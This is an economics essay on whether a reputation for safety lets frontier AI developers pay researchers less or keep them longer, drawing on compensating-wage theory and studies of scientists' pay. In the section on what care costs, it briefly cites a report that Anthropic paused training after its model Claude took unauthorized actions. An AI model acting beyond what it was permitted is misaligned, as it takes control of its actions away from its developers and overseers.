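# Can a reputation for safety pay for itself through cheaper and more loyal AI researchers?

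## The claim that a reputation for safety pays for itself in hiring

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known. They differ in how much they spend to keep those models from doing harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a model pursues goals its developers never intended. A developer that takes more care than its rivals bears costs that they avoid. Unless it recovers those costs somehow, it will tend to be at a competitive disadvantage.

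A reputation for safety might save an AI developer money on researchers. They are scarce and expensive, and some of them worry about what they are building. Those researchers may accept less pay to join a careful developer, or stay there when a rival offers more. The strong version of the argument is that these savings cover the whole cost of being careful, and the weak version is that they cover some of it. The weak version is easier to defend and would still matter, because a company deciding how careful to be will look at the cost net of any savings.

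Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that even if every company preferred to develop AI at close to the level of risk that is best for society, they might fail to do so, because each gains by moving faster than the others. In most industries, customers, courts and regulators discourage companies from taking too much risk. The three thought those pressures looked weaker in AI, partly because buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is. Their argument depends on there being some advantage in coming first, and they granted that companies entering a market late often do better, since they can learn from the leader's research. Where that is so, being careful costs a company less, and its reputation for safety has less cost to recover.

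On their account, low exposure is one of the things that would make companies more willing to take care. Exposure is what a company stands to lose by acting responsibly when others do not. A hiring advantage would reduce that loss. It would also come from researchers, who are probably better judges of a company's safety than its customers are, since they understand the technology and many of them know someone at the company they are thinking of joining.

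Anthropic has cited competition as a reason for taking on fewer obligations. Its earlier safety policy committed it to stop training any model that crossed a set capability threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. The company dropped that pledge, and one executive explained, according to Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic warned in the new policy, quoted by PC Gamer, that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

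### What care costs

The safety cost is what a developer gives up by being more careful than its rivals. It comes mainly from staff, computing power, delayed releases and refused business.

Safety and security work can take staff away from improving the products that customers pay for. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. In November it announced that more than 100 additional engineers would move to its safety team, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026).

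Suppose two developers each own 100,000 chips. The careful one uses 10,000 of them to test its models for dangerous behaviour, while its rival uses 2,000. The careful developer's extra safety testing takes up the computing power of 8,000 chips, which it could have used to train a better model or serve more customers.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, and to improve its alignment, or how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than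 a few months apart.

The clearest case of refused business is Anthropic's dispute with the United States government. The company refused to permit all lawful military uses of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a security risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by October a district court had largely sided with Anthropic, a divided appeals panel had then upheld the designation, and the company had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic also warned in its prospectus, the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public, that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases.

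These examples probably overstate the cost a little. The definition is comparative, so a company loses no ground by waiting to the extent that its competitors wait too. Deutscher noted that a few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had taken a similar step with its own next flagship model. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) had already described both companies slowing some releases and pausing some training. Some of the spending would also make sense for a company with no interest in safety, because a developer that guards its weights against theft is guarding its most valuable property.

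A company's public statements are an uncertain guide to how much safety costs it, since it has reason to stress its sacrifices to recruits and play them down to investors. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the prospectus played them down. He read it as understating Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and as making clear that the company would not slow development on its own. He wrote this about a month before Anthropic announced the six-week delay, so either the company was more willing than its prospectus suggested or it expected OpenAI to delay too.

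An offset is a gain that pays back part of the cost of safety. It could come from customers who trust the company, or from a regulator who goes easier on a company with a good record. The argument about researchers concerns the gains from hiring and keeping them.

### Who competes for whom

A handful of companies hire from the same small pool of people. Anthropic's rivals for top researchers and engineers include Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). These companies also invest in one another and rely on the same cloud providers, and staff constantly move between them. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that in a single month of 2026, Google lost the prominent researcher Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic.

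In August 2026 Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade. Employees can also receive equity, meaning company shares or rights to shares that they usually earn over several years, and this can be worth far more than the salary. Hale (2026) reported in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that by November staff cost the company over $100,000 per person per month, counting all employees and not only researchers. That comes to more than $1.2 million a year for the average employee, though employees take home less than the company spends on them.

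A few people get far larger offers. *What makes people say no to a $100 million job offer?* (MacLellan, 2025) reports that multiple sources confirmed signing bonuses of $100 million, and yearly packages at least that large. Meta reportedly offered one researcher, Andrew Tulloch of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, $1.5 billion over at least six years, a figure Meta disputes. The economist Ajay Agrawal told MacLellan that such sums can be rational. If one model ends up with most of the market, its developer can spread the cost of building it over hundreds of millions of users, so even a slightly better team is worth a great deal.

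With pay at this level, small concessions add up. An employee who gives up five per cent of $1.2 million saves the company $60,000 a year. But researchers will give up only so much for a cause, as public bodies have found. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that senior technical staff in the European offices of leading AI companies can earn $241,000 to $422,000 before equity, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute and $52,000 to $109,000 at the European Union's AI Office. The paper treats pay as a major barrier to recruiting these staff into government. People who care about safety above all can already work on it at a public institution for less than half the money, but too few suitable people seem willing to. A frontier developer with a good reputation asks for a much smaller sacrifice.

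Researchers told Axios that they also care about access to computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to follow their own technical approach. A careful developer may do well on influence but badly on computing power if it has set aside a share of its chips for testing. The effort behind a reputation for safety can therefore weaken some of the developer's other attractions.

### The argument in five premises

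Set out in full, the claim that safety pays for itself in hiring needs all of the following.

1. Some AI researchers value safety in an employer enough to give something up for it. This would be false if researchers choosing between otherwise similar offers took no notice of how careful each company was.

2. Enough of them do to affect the marginal hire, the last person an employer needs to attract, whose preferences set the pay when everyone at a level is paid alike. If a developer needs 100 researchers and only 40 care about safety, it has to offer a wage that satisfies the other 60, and the 40 collect that wage as well. The premise fails if careful developers have to fill their last posts with people who are indifferent to safety.

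3. The preference turns into something of value to the employer: lower pay, longer stays, or better recruits for the same money. (Economists call a difference in pay that makes up for a job's other attractions or drawbacks a compensating wage differential.) A careful developer that paid as much as its rivals, lost people as fast and hired no better ones would refute it.

4. The gain is large beside the safety cost. It would be enough, to refute this, to find that the savings on staff came to a small fraction of what the developer lost through delay, diverted chips and engineers, and refused contracts.

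5. The gain lasts as the company grows and pays more of its wages in shares. It would not, if the advantage faded once the company had hired most of the people who share its concerns, or once its shares had become reason enough to join.

The strong version of the argument needs every one of these conditions to hold, but some failures do less damage than others. If the savings are real but small, being careful still costs a developer somewhat less than it appears to. If too few researchers care about safety to change the going rate, a developer might still save money on those whose pay it negotiates individually, which is how pay is set at the very top of this market. If no researchers care about safety, the argument fails completely, but this is the least likely of the failures.

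The three gains need not appear together either. Jennifer Chatman, who studies organisational culture at the University of California, Berkeley, told MacLellan that culture never makes up for weaker pay, but that when pay is competitive, people who choose a company for its culture perform better and stay longer. If she is right, most of the benefit of a safety reputation will come from better performance and longer stays rather than lower salaries. Longer stays are worth money because departures interrupt research projects, unsettle the colleagues left behind, and force the company to pay again to recruit from the same small circle.

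Researchers outside a company respond to its reputation for safety, which can differ from how careful it is. If a developer could earn that reputation with little more than good publicity, it would get the savings without paying for real care. A developer whose care went unnoticed would save nothing to offset what it spent. The savings therefore give developers a reason to be careful only to the extent that researchers can tell real care from reputation.

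Anthropic is the obvious test case, and its own accounts partly support the argument. It told MacLellan in 2025 that it attracts and keeps people because of its research quality, its commitment to safety and its record of breakthroughs, but did not say how much each contributes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many of the company's recruits had joined because it was known for some responsible practice. One unnamed source told Axios that Amodei has also expressed concern about newcomers who come for the money and not the mission.

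Researchers who believe in a company's mission and researchers who expect its shares to rise can both turn down a rival's offer. Agrawal spoke to researchers involved in the 2025 bidding, and some of those who turned down enormous offers told him they believed in their company's mission. Many others held shares in a young company and thought the shares might end up worth more than the offer. A researcher who stays for the shares is as loyal as a believer while the shares look promising, but has not accepted lower pay for the sake of safety.

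## How an attractive job comes to pay less

A researcher who accepts lower pay for the sake of safety is giving up part of her salary to buy a job she likes better than the alternatives. Economists have thought about pay this way since the eighteenth century. Their theory explains how large the employer's wage discount will be, and why an employer whose staff love their jobs may still get no discount.

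*Inequalities Arising from the Nature of the Employments Themselves*, a part of Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), lists five things that make up for low pay in some trades and offset high pay in others. The first is how agreeable the work is. A collier earned more in eight hours than a blacksmith usually did in twelve, because his work was dirtier, more dangerous and underground. The public executioner had the most detestable job of all and earned more for the amount of work he did than anyone in a common trade. Smith thought respect had the opposite effect, because honour made up much of the reward in the honourable professions.

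He also explained why hunters and fishermen were so poor. Many people enjoyed the work, so more of them took it up than could make a comfortable living from it. If few people had enjoyed hunting, buyers of game would have had to pay enough to attract people who would rather do something else, and a hunter who loved the work would have earned that much too.

The modern statement of the theory is Sherwin Rosen's *The Theory of Equalizing Differences* (1986). Williams's lecture notes, *Equalizing wage differentials* (2015), go through the simplest case, in which all workers are equally productive and every job is either clean or dirty. For each worker, Z is the extra pay that would make a dirty job as good to her as a clean one. She takes the dirty job if it pays more than Z extra. For each firm, B is the output per worker it would lose by cleaning up. The firm cleans up if B is less than the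 extra pay for dirty jobs, because it would save that extra pay on each worker.

The pay gap, Δw, settles where the number of workers willing to do dirty jobs equals the number of dirty jobs on offer. If G(Δw) is the share of workers whose Z is below the gap, and F(Δw) is the share of firms whose B is below it, then G(Δw) = 1 − F(Δw). The workers who most dislike dirty jobs end up at the firms that can make jobs clean most cheaply.

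In Rosen's model, every clean employer saves more on wages than it spends on being clean, because saving on wages is the only reason to clean up and any firm that would lose money by it stays dirty. An AI developer might be careful for other reasons, such as conviction or fear of lawsuits, and may lose money on it. The existence of careful developers is therefore not evidence for the strong version of the claim about safety, that cheaper researchers cover the cost.

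### The marginal hire

Suppose rivals pay researchers $1 million a year and one developer has a reputation for safety. Of 1,000 equally good researchers, 200 value a safe employer at $300,000 a year, 300 value it at $100,000, and 500 put no value on it. (These figures are invented, and nobody knows how large the safety-minded group really is.) Safety here is an amenity, a feature of the job other than pay that some workers value. Each researcher adds the value they place on safety to the developer's pay offer and compares the total with the $1 million that rivals pay.

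Suppose the safe developer pays everyone the same wage. If it needs 150 people, it can pay $700,000, because 200 people are just willing to work there at that wage. Its wage discount, the share it saves compared with what the same people would otherwise cost, is 30 per cent. If it needs 400, it also has to attract people who value safety at only $100,000, so it pays everyone $900,000. If it needs 600, it has to hire 100 people who do not care about safety at all, so it pays everyone the full $1 million, though 500 of them would have taken less.

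The developer could instead bargain with each researcher separately and pay each the least she would accept. The table shows how much the developer would save per year under each approach, compared with paying everyone $1 million.

| Researchers needed | Uniform pay | Saving with uniform pay | Saving with individual bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | $700,000 | $45 million | $45 million |
| 400 | $900,000 | $40 million | $80 million |
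| 600 | $1,000,000 | None | $90 million |

If a company pays all its researchers the same, an extra hire costs it her wage plus the raises it must give everyone else. A developer with 200 researchers at $700,000 each has a payroll of $140 million. If it must raise everyone's pay to $900,000 to hire one more, the payroll rises to $180.9 million, so the 201st researcher costs it $40.9 million. Real researchers' preferences presumably vary more smoothly than in this example, so the cost of growing would rise in smaller steps.

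Individual bargaining avoids the problem, but the developer has to know how much each candidate cares. Candidates have good reason not to reveal this, because saying in an interview that she could never work anywhere else weakens a candidate's bargaining position. Staff also talk to each other, and the most committed researcher in a team may not stay committed once she learns that an indifferent colleague earns $300,000 more for the same work. The savings in the last column are therefore best read as upper limits.

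Some researchers may dislike safety rules, which can require them to wait for approval or give up a promising experiment. Suppose 300 of the 500 who put no value on safety would want an extra $100,000 to accept the rules. A developer that needs 700 people or fewer can hire enough without those 300. One that needs 750 and pays everyone the same must raise pay to $1.1 million, and its reputation for safety then costs it $75 million a year. If it negotiated pay with each person, it would pay the premium to only 50 people and still save $85 million overall. A developer could face this problem with far fewer hires in a narrow specialism, where it may need most of the people who can do the job.

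When a developer pays everyone $1 million, the people who would have taken less earn what economists call a rent, meaning pay above what it would take to keep them in the job. At 600 researchers the rents come to $90 million a year, which the developer would save if it paid each person only enough to stay. But the rents also help it keep staff. A researcher who values safety at $300,000 and earns $1 million will turn down any offer from a rival below $1.3 million. If the developer had paid her $700,000, she would leave for anything over $1 million. An employer can use the value of its reputation to pay staff less or to keep them, but any part it takes as lower pay no longer gives them a reason to stay. So even if careful and careless developers pay the same, the careful ones may have an advantage in keeping people.

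Mas (2025) points out in *Non-Wage Amenities*, a review of the research, that governments tax pay but not pleasant working conditions. At a tax rate of 40 per cent, a researcher who gives up $100,000 in salary loses only $60,000 of take-home pay, so she needs to value safety at $60,000 a year to accept the cut. People in high tax brackets should therefore be unusually willing to trade pay for working conditions they value.

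Another complication is that staff share some amenities. A chair serves one person, for example, while a single delay to a training run serves everyone who cares about it. Mas shows that an employer should add to a shared amenity until the pay each worker would give up for a little more of it, multiplied by the number of workers, equals the extra cost. That favours large employers. But his calculation treats all workers as alike, and where they differ, a growing company spreads the cost over people who care less and less about the amenity. In the example, the total saving rises to $60 million at 200 researchers, falls to about $20 million at 201, rises again to $50 million at 500, and falls to zero at 501.

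### Matching people to missions

Much of the pay at the top of the AI market depends on results. Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) examines this kind of pay for workers who care whether their employer succeeds at its mission. A mission, in their sense, can be what an organisation does or how it does it, so a for-profit company can have one. They mention the Body Shop, the cosmetics chain that campaigned against animal testing.

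In their model, an employer hires one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails, and her effort equals the probability of success. The employer cannot observe her effort, so it pays a low fixed wage plus a bonus, b, if the project succeeds. Success is worth π to the employer. If the worker shares the mission, success is also worth θ to her, on top of the bonus. She chooses an effort of b + θ. If her other job prospects are poor, the employer does best with a bonus of (π − θ)/2, which leads her to choose an effort of (π + θ)/2, or with no bonus if θ is greater than π. A worker who cares more about the mission therefore works harder for a smaller bonus.

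For example, success might be worth $6 million to a developer, while effort costs the researcher $5 million times the square of the probability of success. An unmotivated researcher is offered a $3 million bonus for success and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. One who values success at $2 million is offered a $2 million bonus and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Before fixed wages, the developer's expected gain rises from $0.9 million to $1.6 million. Of that $0.7 million increase, $0.1 million comes from paying less in bonuses on average and $0.6 million comes from better work.

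This changes if rivals are very profitable and bid for her. The developer then has to raise the bonus to match what she could get by leaving, which Besley and Ghatak call the outside option effect. She will still accept a bonus that is smaller by θ, $2 million in the example, but she works no harder than an unmotivated researcher with the same prospects. This second case is probably closer to the AI industry, since leading developers bid for each other's staff. It implies that a careful developer gains from lower pay and not from extra effort. Jennifer Chatman's view that people who choose a company for its culture perform better but do not overlook low pay fits the first case better.

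Besley and Ghatak then let employers and workers choose each other. The only stable outcome pairs every worker with an employer that shares her mission, because matched pairs produce more value than mismatched ones. They cite evidence from American hospitals, where for-profits rely more on performance bonuses for managers than nonprofits do. When managed care increased competition, nonprofit hospitals tied their top managers' pay more closely to economic performance, which is consistent with the outside option effect. This evidence is suggestive at best, since the legal ban on distributing profits could also make nonprofits wary of bonuses.

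Applied to AI developers, the model is optimistic. It assumes that employers can tell exactly who shares their mission and that there are as many such workers as jobs for them, so the problem of the marginal hire never comes up. The extra effort also depends on the worker caring whether the project succeeds. A researcher who mainly wants a clear conscience might take lower pay, as in Rosen's theory, but she has no special reason to work harder, because her conscience is clear whether or not the project succeeds.

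An employer can also abandon the purpose that attracted its staff, a problem Besley and Ghatak discuss as "mission drift". Workers who expect the change are hard to recruit, and those it surprises lose motivation. Anthropic ran this risk when it dropped its pledge to stop training under certain conditions. An employer that can bind itself to a mission may benefit from choosing one partway between its own preference and its workers', because it can then pay smaller bonuses. But an organisation whose mission suits its staff becomes reluctant to change direction, since any change would reduce their motivation.

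### Why raw comparisons mislead

The obvious test of the theory, comparing pay in pleasant and unpleasant jobs, usually gives the wrong answer. Mas reports that jobs with better amenities tend to pay more. In the United States in 2014, benefits such as health insurance and pensions were more than twice as large a share of total compensation for workers near the top of the wage distribution as for those near the bottom.

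Part of the explanation is that workers differ in ability. Rosen argued, in a passage quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, that workers who can earn more will "spend" some of that earning power on better conditions. For example, a researcher who could earn $2 million at a rival might take $1.8 million at a careful developer, while a less able researcher earns $1 million at the rival. Comparing their salaries would make the careful developer appear to pay 80 per cent more, even though the first researcher accepted 10 per cent less than the rival would have paid.

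Brown, in *Equalizing Differences in the Labor Market* (1980), tried to remove this bias by following the same young men from job to job, so that lasting differences in ability would cancel out. Many of his estimates still had the wrong sign, linking worse conditions to lower pay. As Williams points out, Brown knew only the average conditions in each occupation, not those in each man's job, and people who change jobs may differ from people who do not. Stern, in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (1999), found a better solution by comparing several job offers made to the same person.

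Profit sharing causes a similar problem. A company with unusually high profits can share them with staff through both higher pay and better conditions. A developer whose models sell well, for example, can afford both high salaries and months of safety testing. Safer companies would then tend to pay more, even if every researcher would have accepted lower pay to work at one.

Searching for a job also takes time and effort. Offers arrive one at a time, and people take a decent one without waiting to see every alternative. One researcher can therefore have both better pay and better conditions than another who is equally able. This could not happen under Rosen's assumption that everyone knows what jobs are on offer.

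Even a real discount may not show up in wages, because an employer that improves one condition can worsen another. Mas cites a study of American workplaces after safety inspections, which found that up to 40 per cent of what workers gave up for safer jobs came out of fringe benefits. A careful developer might similarly get its discount through longer hours or smaller share grants, which a comparison of salaries would miss.

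The theory fits the evidence better where a law changes conditions for everyone at once. In the 1910s, American states began requiring employers to compensate workers injured on the job. According to Williams, the economists Fishback and Kantor tracked wages in three dangerous industries as the laws came in. Wages fell in coal mining and lumber milling, by amounts consistent with workers paying the full cost of the new benefit. They fell much less in the building trades, where workers had unions. The result supports Rosen, but it may apply less to AI researchers, because nearly every miner values injury compensation, while many researchers may not care how careful their employer is.

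### What workers' moves reveal

In *Ranking Firms Using Revealed Preference*, Sorkin (2017) used workers' moves between employers to infer which ones they preferred, without having to list and price every amenity. If more workers move from company B to company A than the other way, and A pays less, then A must offer something else that they value. He applied this to about half a million employers in 27 American states between 2000 and 2008, using a method related to Google's for ranking web pages. An employer ranks highly if it attracts people from other highly ranked employers and loses few of its own. He corrected for company size, the number of offers each company made, and layoffs.

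Of the moves directly from one employer to another, 43 per cent were to companies that generally paid less. Sorkin counted only 40 per cent of the moves to lower-paying companies as real improvements for the worker, and attributed the rest to layoffs and personal circumstances.

Differences between employers accounted for about 21 per cent of the variation in earnings. Roughly 70 per cent of that part reflected compensating differentials, and the other 30 per cent reflected rents, meaning that some companies were better to work for overall. Compensating differentials between employers therefore explain at least 15 per cent of the variation in earnings. (Their share of the employer part is "over half" in the abstract of the version published in 2018.) The 15 per cent is a share of the variation in pay, not the portion of her salary that a typical worker gives up.

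Sorkin's results are good evidence that amenities have more than a minor influence on pay, but much weaker evidence about safety in particular. His data did not include hours, so some of what looks like a pleasant workplace is just a shorter week, although he estimated that hours explained only about 15 per cent of the differentials between sectors. His method also assumes that workers broadly agree on which employers are best. If a fifth of researchers value safety highly and the rest ignore it, much of its effect would appear in his figures as personal taste. Industry and location together account for about 60 per cent of the differences he found in amenities. The leading American AI developers are in the same industry and mostly in the same part of California, so only the remaining 40 per cent or so resembles the differences between them.

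## Evidence that scientists accept lower pay for research freedom

The best evidence on how much pay researchers will give up for a job they prefer is about research freedom rather than safety. Some companies let their scientists publish in journals and pursue their own projects, while others keep results secret and assign the work. A scientist who accepts lower pay for the freedom to publish is making roughly the same choice as an AI researcher who would accept lower pay to work at a company with a reputation for safety.

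### Several offers to the same biologist

Between June 1998 and June 1999, Stern surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research jobs. Most were postdocs, meaning researchers on temporary contracts. He found them through four American research institutions, two job fairs and a website where biologists posted their résumés. He excluded jobs outside research and people with only one offer, which left 66 biologists with 166 offers. Companies made about 40 per cent of the offers, and medical centres, universities and government laboratories made the rest. The average salary was about $62,000.

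Comparing offers made to the same biologist avoids the bias caused by differences in ability between people. Stern could make this comparison for 123 of the offers. The table shows how much more or less an offer paid if it came with permission to publish. The figures are exact percentage conversions of Stern's logarithmic estimates, which he read directly as percentages, slightly overstating the differences. The ranges are approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from his standard errors.

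| Comparison | Salary with permission to publish | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Between different biologists | 3% higher | 28% lower to 47% higher |
| Between offers to the same biologist | 24% lower | 5% to 38% lower |
| Same biologist, adjusting for promotion prospects, signing bonus and share options | 21% lower | 4% to 35% lower |
| Same biologist, adjusting for type of employer as well | 16% lower | 31% lower to 2% higher |
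| Same biologist and adjustments, without academic jobs | 13% lower | 26% lower to 2% higher |

Stern summarised the pay discount as 25 per cent, which is close to the result of the simplest comparison of offers to the same person. The discount for jobs outside universities, which is more relevant to AI developers, is about half as large. The discount appears only when comparing offers made to the same person.

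The evidence is also thinner than the total of 123 offers suggests, because more than nine in ten allowed publishing and only about ten did not. Those ten or so are informative only if the same biologist also had an offer that allowed publishing. A couple of unusually generous offers from companies that barred publishing could have changed the result a lot.

Stern also measured freedom by whether an offer let the biologist continue her existing research. Just under half of the offers did, so this comparison does not depend on a handful of unusual jobs. Those offers paid the same person about 22 per cent less. The gap fell to 10 per cent, and was no longer statistically significant, once he adjusted for the type of employer and the rest of the package. When he put all his measures into one comparison, continuing one's own research went with 16 per cent lower pay, while permission to publish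 went with only 6 per cent lower pay, which was indistinguishable from zero. So biologists may have accepted lower pay mostly to continue their own work, with permission to publish tending to come with it. Up-to-date equipment went with higher pay in the full sample and made no difference to pay outside academic jobs, which is a small warning against assuming that researchers will accept less in return for more computing power.

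He also asked people to rank their offers. Of the 53 who did, 26 ranked the same offer first for both pay and career advancement, while only 16 ranked the same offer first for both pay and freedom to choose projects.

Stern's published 2004 version uses nearly the same sample and appears to give a smaller discount. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, another set of her lecture notes, counts 164 offers to 66 people. She reports an estimate of −0.19 with fuller controls and reads it as a discount of about 20 per cent (the exact conversion is 17). The published abstract gives no percentage. Some checks in the later version are reassuring. Accepted offers looked much like rejected ones, and people with several offers had received similar ones to people with a single offer. Across both versions, freedom to publish went with pay roughly an eighth to a quarter lower, with a lot of uncertainty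 around either end.

### A taste for science or a ticket of admission

Stern considered two reasons why a company might let its scientists publish, and they have opposite effects on pay. The first is that scientists may like publishing, in which case the company can pay them less. The second is that publishing may help the company's research. A company whose scientists go to conferences and write papers with university colleagues hears about discoveries before they appear in print and can judge which ones matter. The economist Nathan Rosenberg had described this kind of research as a "ticket of admission" to outside knowledge. If this access makes scientists more productive, they can bargain for part of the gain, and their pay goes up.

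In Stern's model, the difference in pay between a company that takes part in open science and one that does not is γ(φβ − α), where γ is the scientist's ability, β is how much open science adds to her output per unit of ability, φ is the share of that gain she captures, and α is her taste for open science. Suppose publishing is worth $30,000 a year to a scientist and raises her output by $40,000, of which she captures a quarter. The open company can pay her $30,000 less because she values publishing, but must pay her $10,000 more for her share of the extra output, so her pay is $20,000 lower there. Before the costs of taking part, the company gains $60,000, from $40,000 of extra output and $20,000 of lower pay.

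The fall in pay that Stern measured is the scientists' taste for science minus whatever share of the productivity gain they received in pay, so it could understate how much they valued research freedom. It also shows that a company can adopt an amenity for business reasons and still pay lower wages because of it.

Safety is less likely to bring such a benefit. A careful developer may learn something useful from testing its models, but if being careful reduces its earnings, it has less to share with staff. Its pay could then be lower than a rival's even if no researcher valued safety. That lower pay would reflect a weaker business rather than offset the cost of safety.

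Stern estimated that a 20 per cent discount on salaries would let a science-oriented company employ nearly 15 per cent more scientists of equal ability on the same budget, if salaries made up two-thirds of its research spending. This gain was about 40 per cent of the productivity advantage that earlier researchers had found in such companies and attributed to better access to knowledge. An AI developer that spent most of its research budget on chips would gain much less from the same discount.

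Williams points out a third possibility, that a biologist may accept less now because she expects her papers, which are a public record of how good a scientist she is, to get her a better job later. The study cannot rule this out, because Stern adjusted for how much each job would help her career using only a single rating, which is a rough measure. If career prospects explain much of the discount, the employer is paying less for people who plan to leave.

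### Many scientists would give up publishing for nothing

Stern's data show what employers offered, but not how much scientists differ from one another. Sauermann and Roach surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to enter the job market for *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014). *The Price of Silence*, an earlier version with 1,400 life scientists, describes the method. Sauermann and Roach asked each person for the lowest salary she would accept for a research job in industry, and varied only the company's rules on publishing. The difference between her answers is the price she puts on publishing.

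The median scientist wanted 18 per cent more pay to take a job that barred publishing, according to Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015). An employer that allows publishing would therefore pay her about 15 per cent less than one that bars it (18 as a share of 118). That is close to Stern's estimates for offers from similar employers, which is somewhat reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses. Stern used real offers, but very few of them barred publishing. Sauermann and Roach had plenty of answers, but their questions were hypothetical, so respondents had nothing at stake.

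Candidates varied widely around the median, though. Some would have refused to give up publishing at almost any salary, while 24 per cent put no value on it. Among those most likely to look for research jobs in industry, more than a third would have given it up for free. A few candidates seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

If a third of the scientists who want jobs in industry do not care about publishing, companies that allow publishing can pay less only as long as the other two thirds are enough to fill their posts.

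The same split also helps secretive companies. As long as they need no more than a third of the scientists, they can hire the ones who do not care and pay no premium. The secretive employers in Stern's sample apparently did pay a premium, even though they made fewer than a tenth of the offers and so, on these figures, should not have needed to. The two groups of scientists were about a decade apart and from different fields, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Other possible explanations are that employers cannot tell which scientists are indifferent, that secret jobs have other drawbacks, or that the ten or so secretive offers in Stern's sample were unrepresentative.

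Another explanation is that the secretive companies wanted very good scientists. Candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who trained at top institutions, wanted more pay to give up publishing. Sauermann and Roach warn that a company that saves money by hiring people who do not care about publishing may end up with less able scientists, and that a company is unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish.

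But these scientists still cost more than others at companies that let them publish, because they expect higher pay whatever the rules are. In an invented example, a very able scientist asks for $150,000 with permission to publish and $190,000 without it, while an average one asks for $100,000 and $110,000. Permission saves the employer $40,000 on the abler scientist, but she still costs $50,000 more than her colleague. Sauermann and Roach (2011), in *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, the working paper behind the later article, add that some companies may even have to pay their scientists extra to get them to publish. If safety works the same way, a careful developer should expect to see the benefit in whom it can hire, and its average salary might not look low.

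Evidence from scientists in general probably overstates how much pay a frontier developer's recruits would give up for research freedom, because those recruits are willing to work in industry. In *A taste for science?*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) found that doctoral students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science than those who wanted academic careers, and cared more about salary and access to resources.

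### Choice experiments on academic jobs

Universities are the employers best known for offering freedom and modest pay. In an experiment published in 2016, the economists Janger and Nowotny studied how academics weigh job features against each other by asking 10,000 researchers around the world to choose among three hypothetical jobs. Early-career researchers saw entry-level posts paying between $25,000 and $65,000, and established researchers saw full professorships. The jobs also differed in teaching load, funding, quality of colleagues, independence and career path.

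An experiment like this uses people's choices between jobs to estimate how much independence is worth to them. If they are equally likely to choose a $50,000 job without independence and a $45,000 job with it, independence is worth $5,000 to them. Because the jobs differ in several ways at once, it is also harder for people to give an answer that makes them look good than if they were asked directly how much they value freedom.

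Early-career researchers were willing to give up substantial pay to set their own research agenda and have a path to a permanent post. Tenured researchers still valued independence but were less willing to trade salary for the conditions that make research productive. Janger and Nowotny found much the same pattern across countries and disciplines. The most popular teaching load was a little over a quarter of researchers' time, contrary to the stereotype that they would rather not teach.

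These people have already chosen, or at least considered, an academic career, so they presumably value freedom more than the average recruit to an AI company. The contrast between career stages may carry over better to AI companies. Young researchers have more use for independence than established ones because they still need to make a name for themselves. If AI researchers are similar, the discount for freedom will be largest among junior staff and smallest among senior staff, whose pay costs a developer most.

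People who take badly paid academic jobs may also misjudge their career prospects. In *The Supply of Innovators / Immigration & Innovation*, Ganguli (2024) describes a survey of 1,330 doctoral students in chemistry that she and two colleagues ran in 2017. On average, the students thought that about a quarter of graduates from their own programme got tenure-track research posts in the United States, but only about 5 per cent did. Some of scientists' apparent willingness to accept lower pay for freedom could therefore come from overestimating their chances of getting such a post.

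Ganguli and her colleagues then gave some of the students their programme's placement record. Those students lowered their estimates of their own chances and became more interested in other careers, but the number who went on to a postdoc did not detectably change. This is consistent with a real taste for research, although a postdoc can also be a way to enter industry or get a visa.

Sauermann and Roach remain the most serious challenge to Stern, because they show that employers can learn little from an average discount about the person they need to hire next. Ganguli still taught Stern's result in a 2024 lecture, as 20 to 25 per cent lower pay for the chance to do one's own research, based on the same 66 biologists. It is a concern that the field's standard reference is still a sample that small.

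### Why AI developers publish less

Giving scientists freedom can also reduce the employer's profit, because they do not always choose the most profitable projects. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) built a model of this trade-off starting from Stern's discount, and Williams sets out the model. A scientist will work for a wage R if she can choose her own approach. Having to follow a different one is as bad for her as losing z in pay. If α is the chance that her own choice would also be the profitable one, a company that keeps control must offer her R + (1 − α)z.

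Suppose a researcher would accept $200,000 if she could choose her own approach, would need another $100,000 to accept being overruled, and would choose the profitable approach 30 per cent of the time. A company that keeps control would overrule her the other 70 per cent of the time, so it has to pay her $270,000. If the profitable approach succeeds half the time it is tried, control raises the chance of success from 15 to 50 per cent. The extra $70,000 is worth paying if success is worth more than $200,000.

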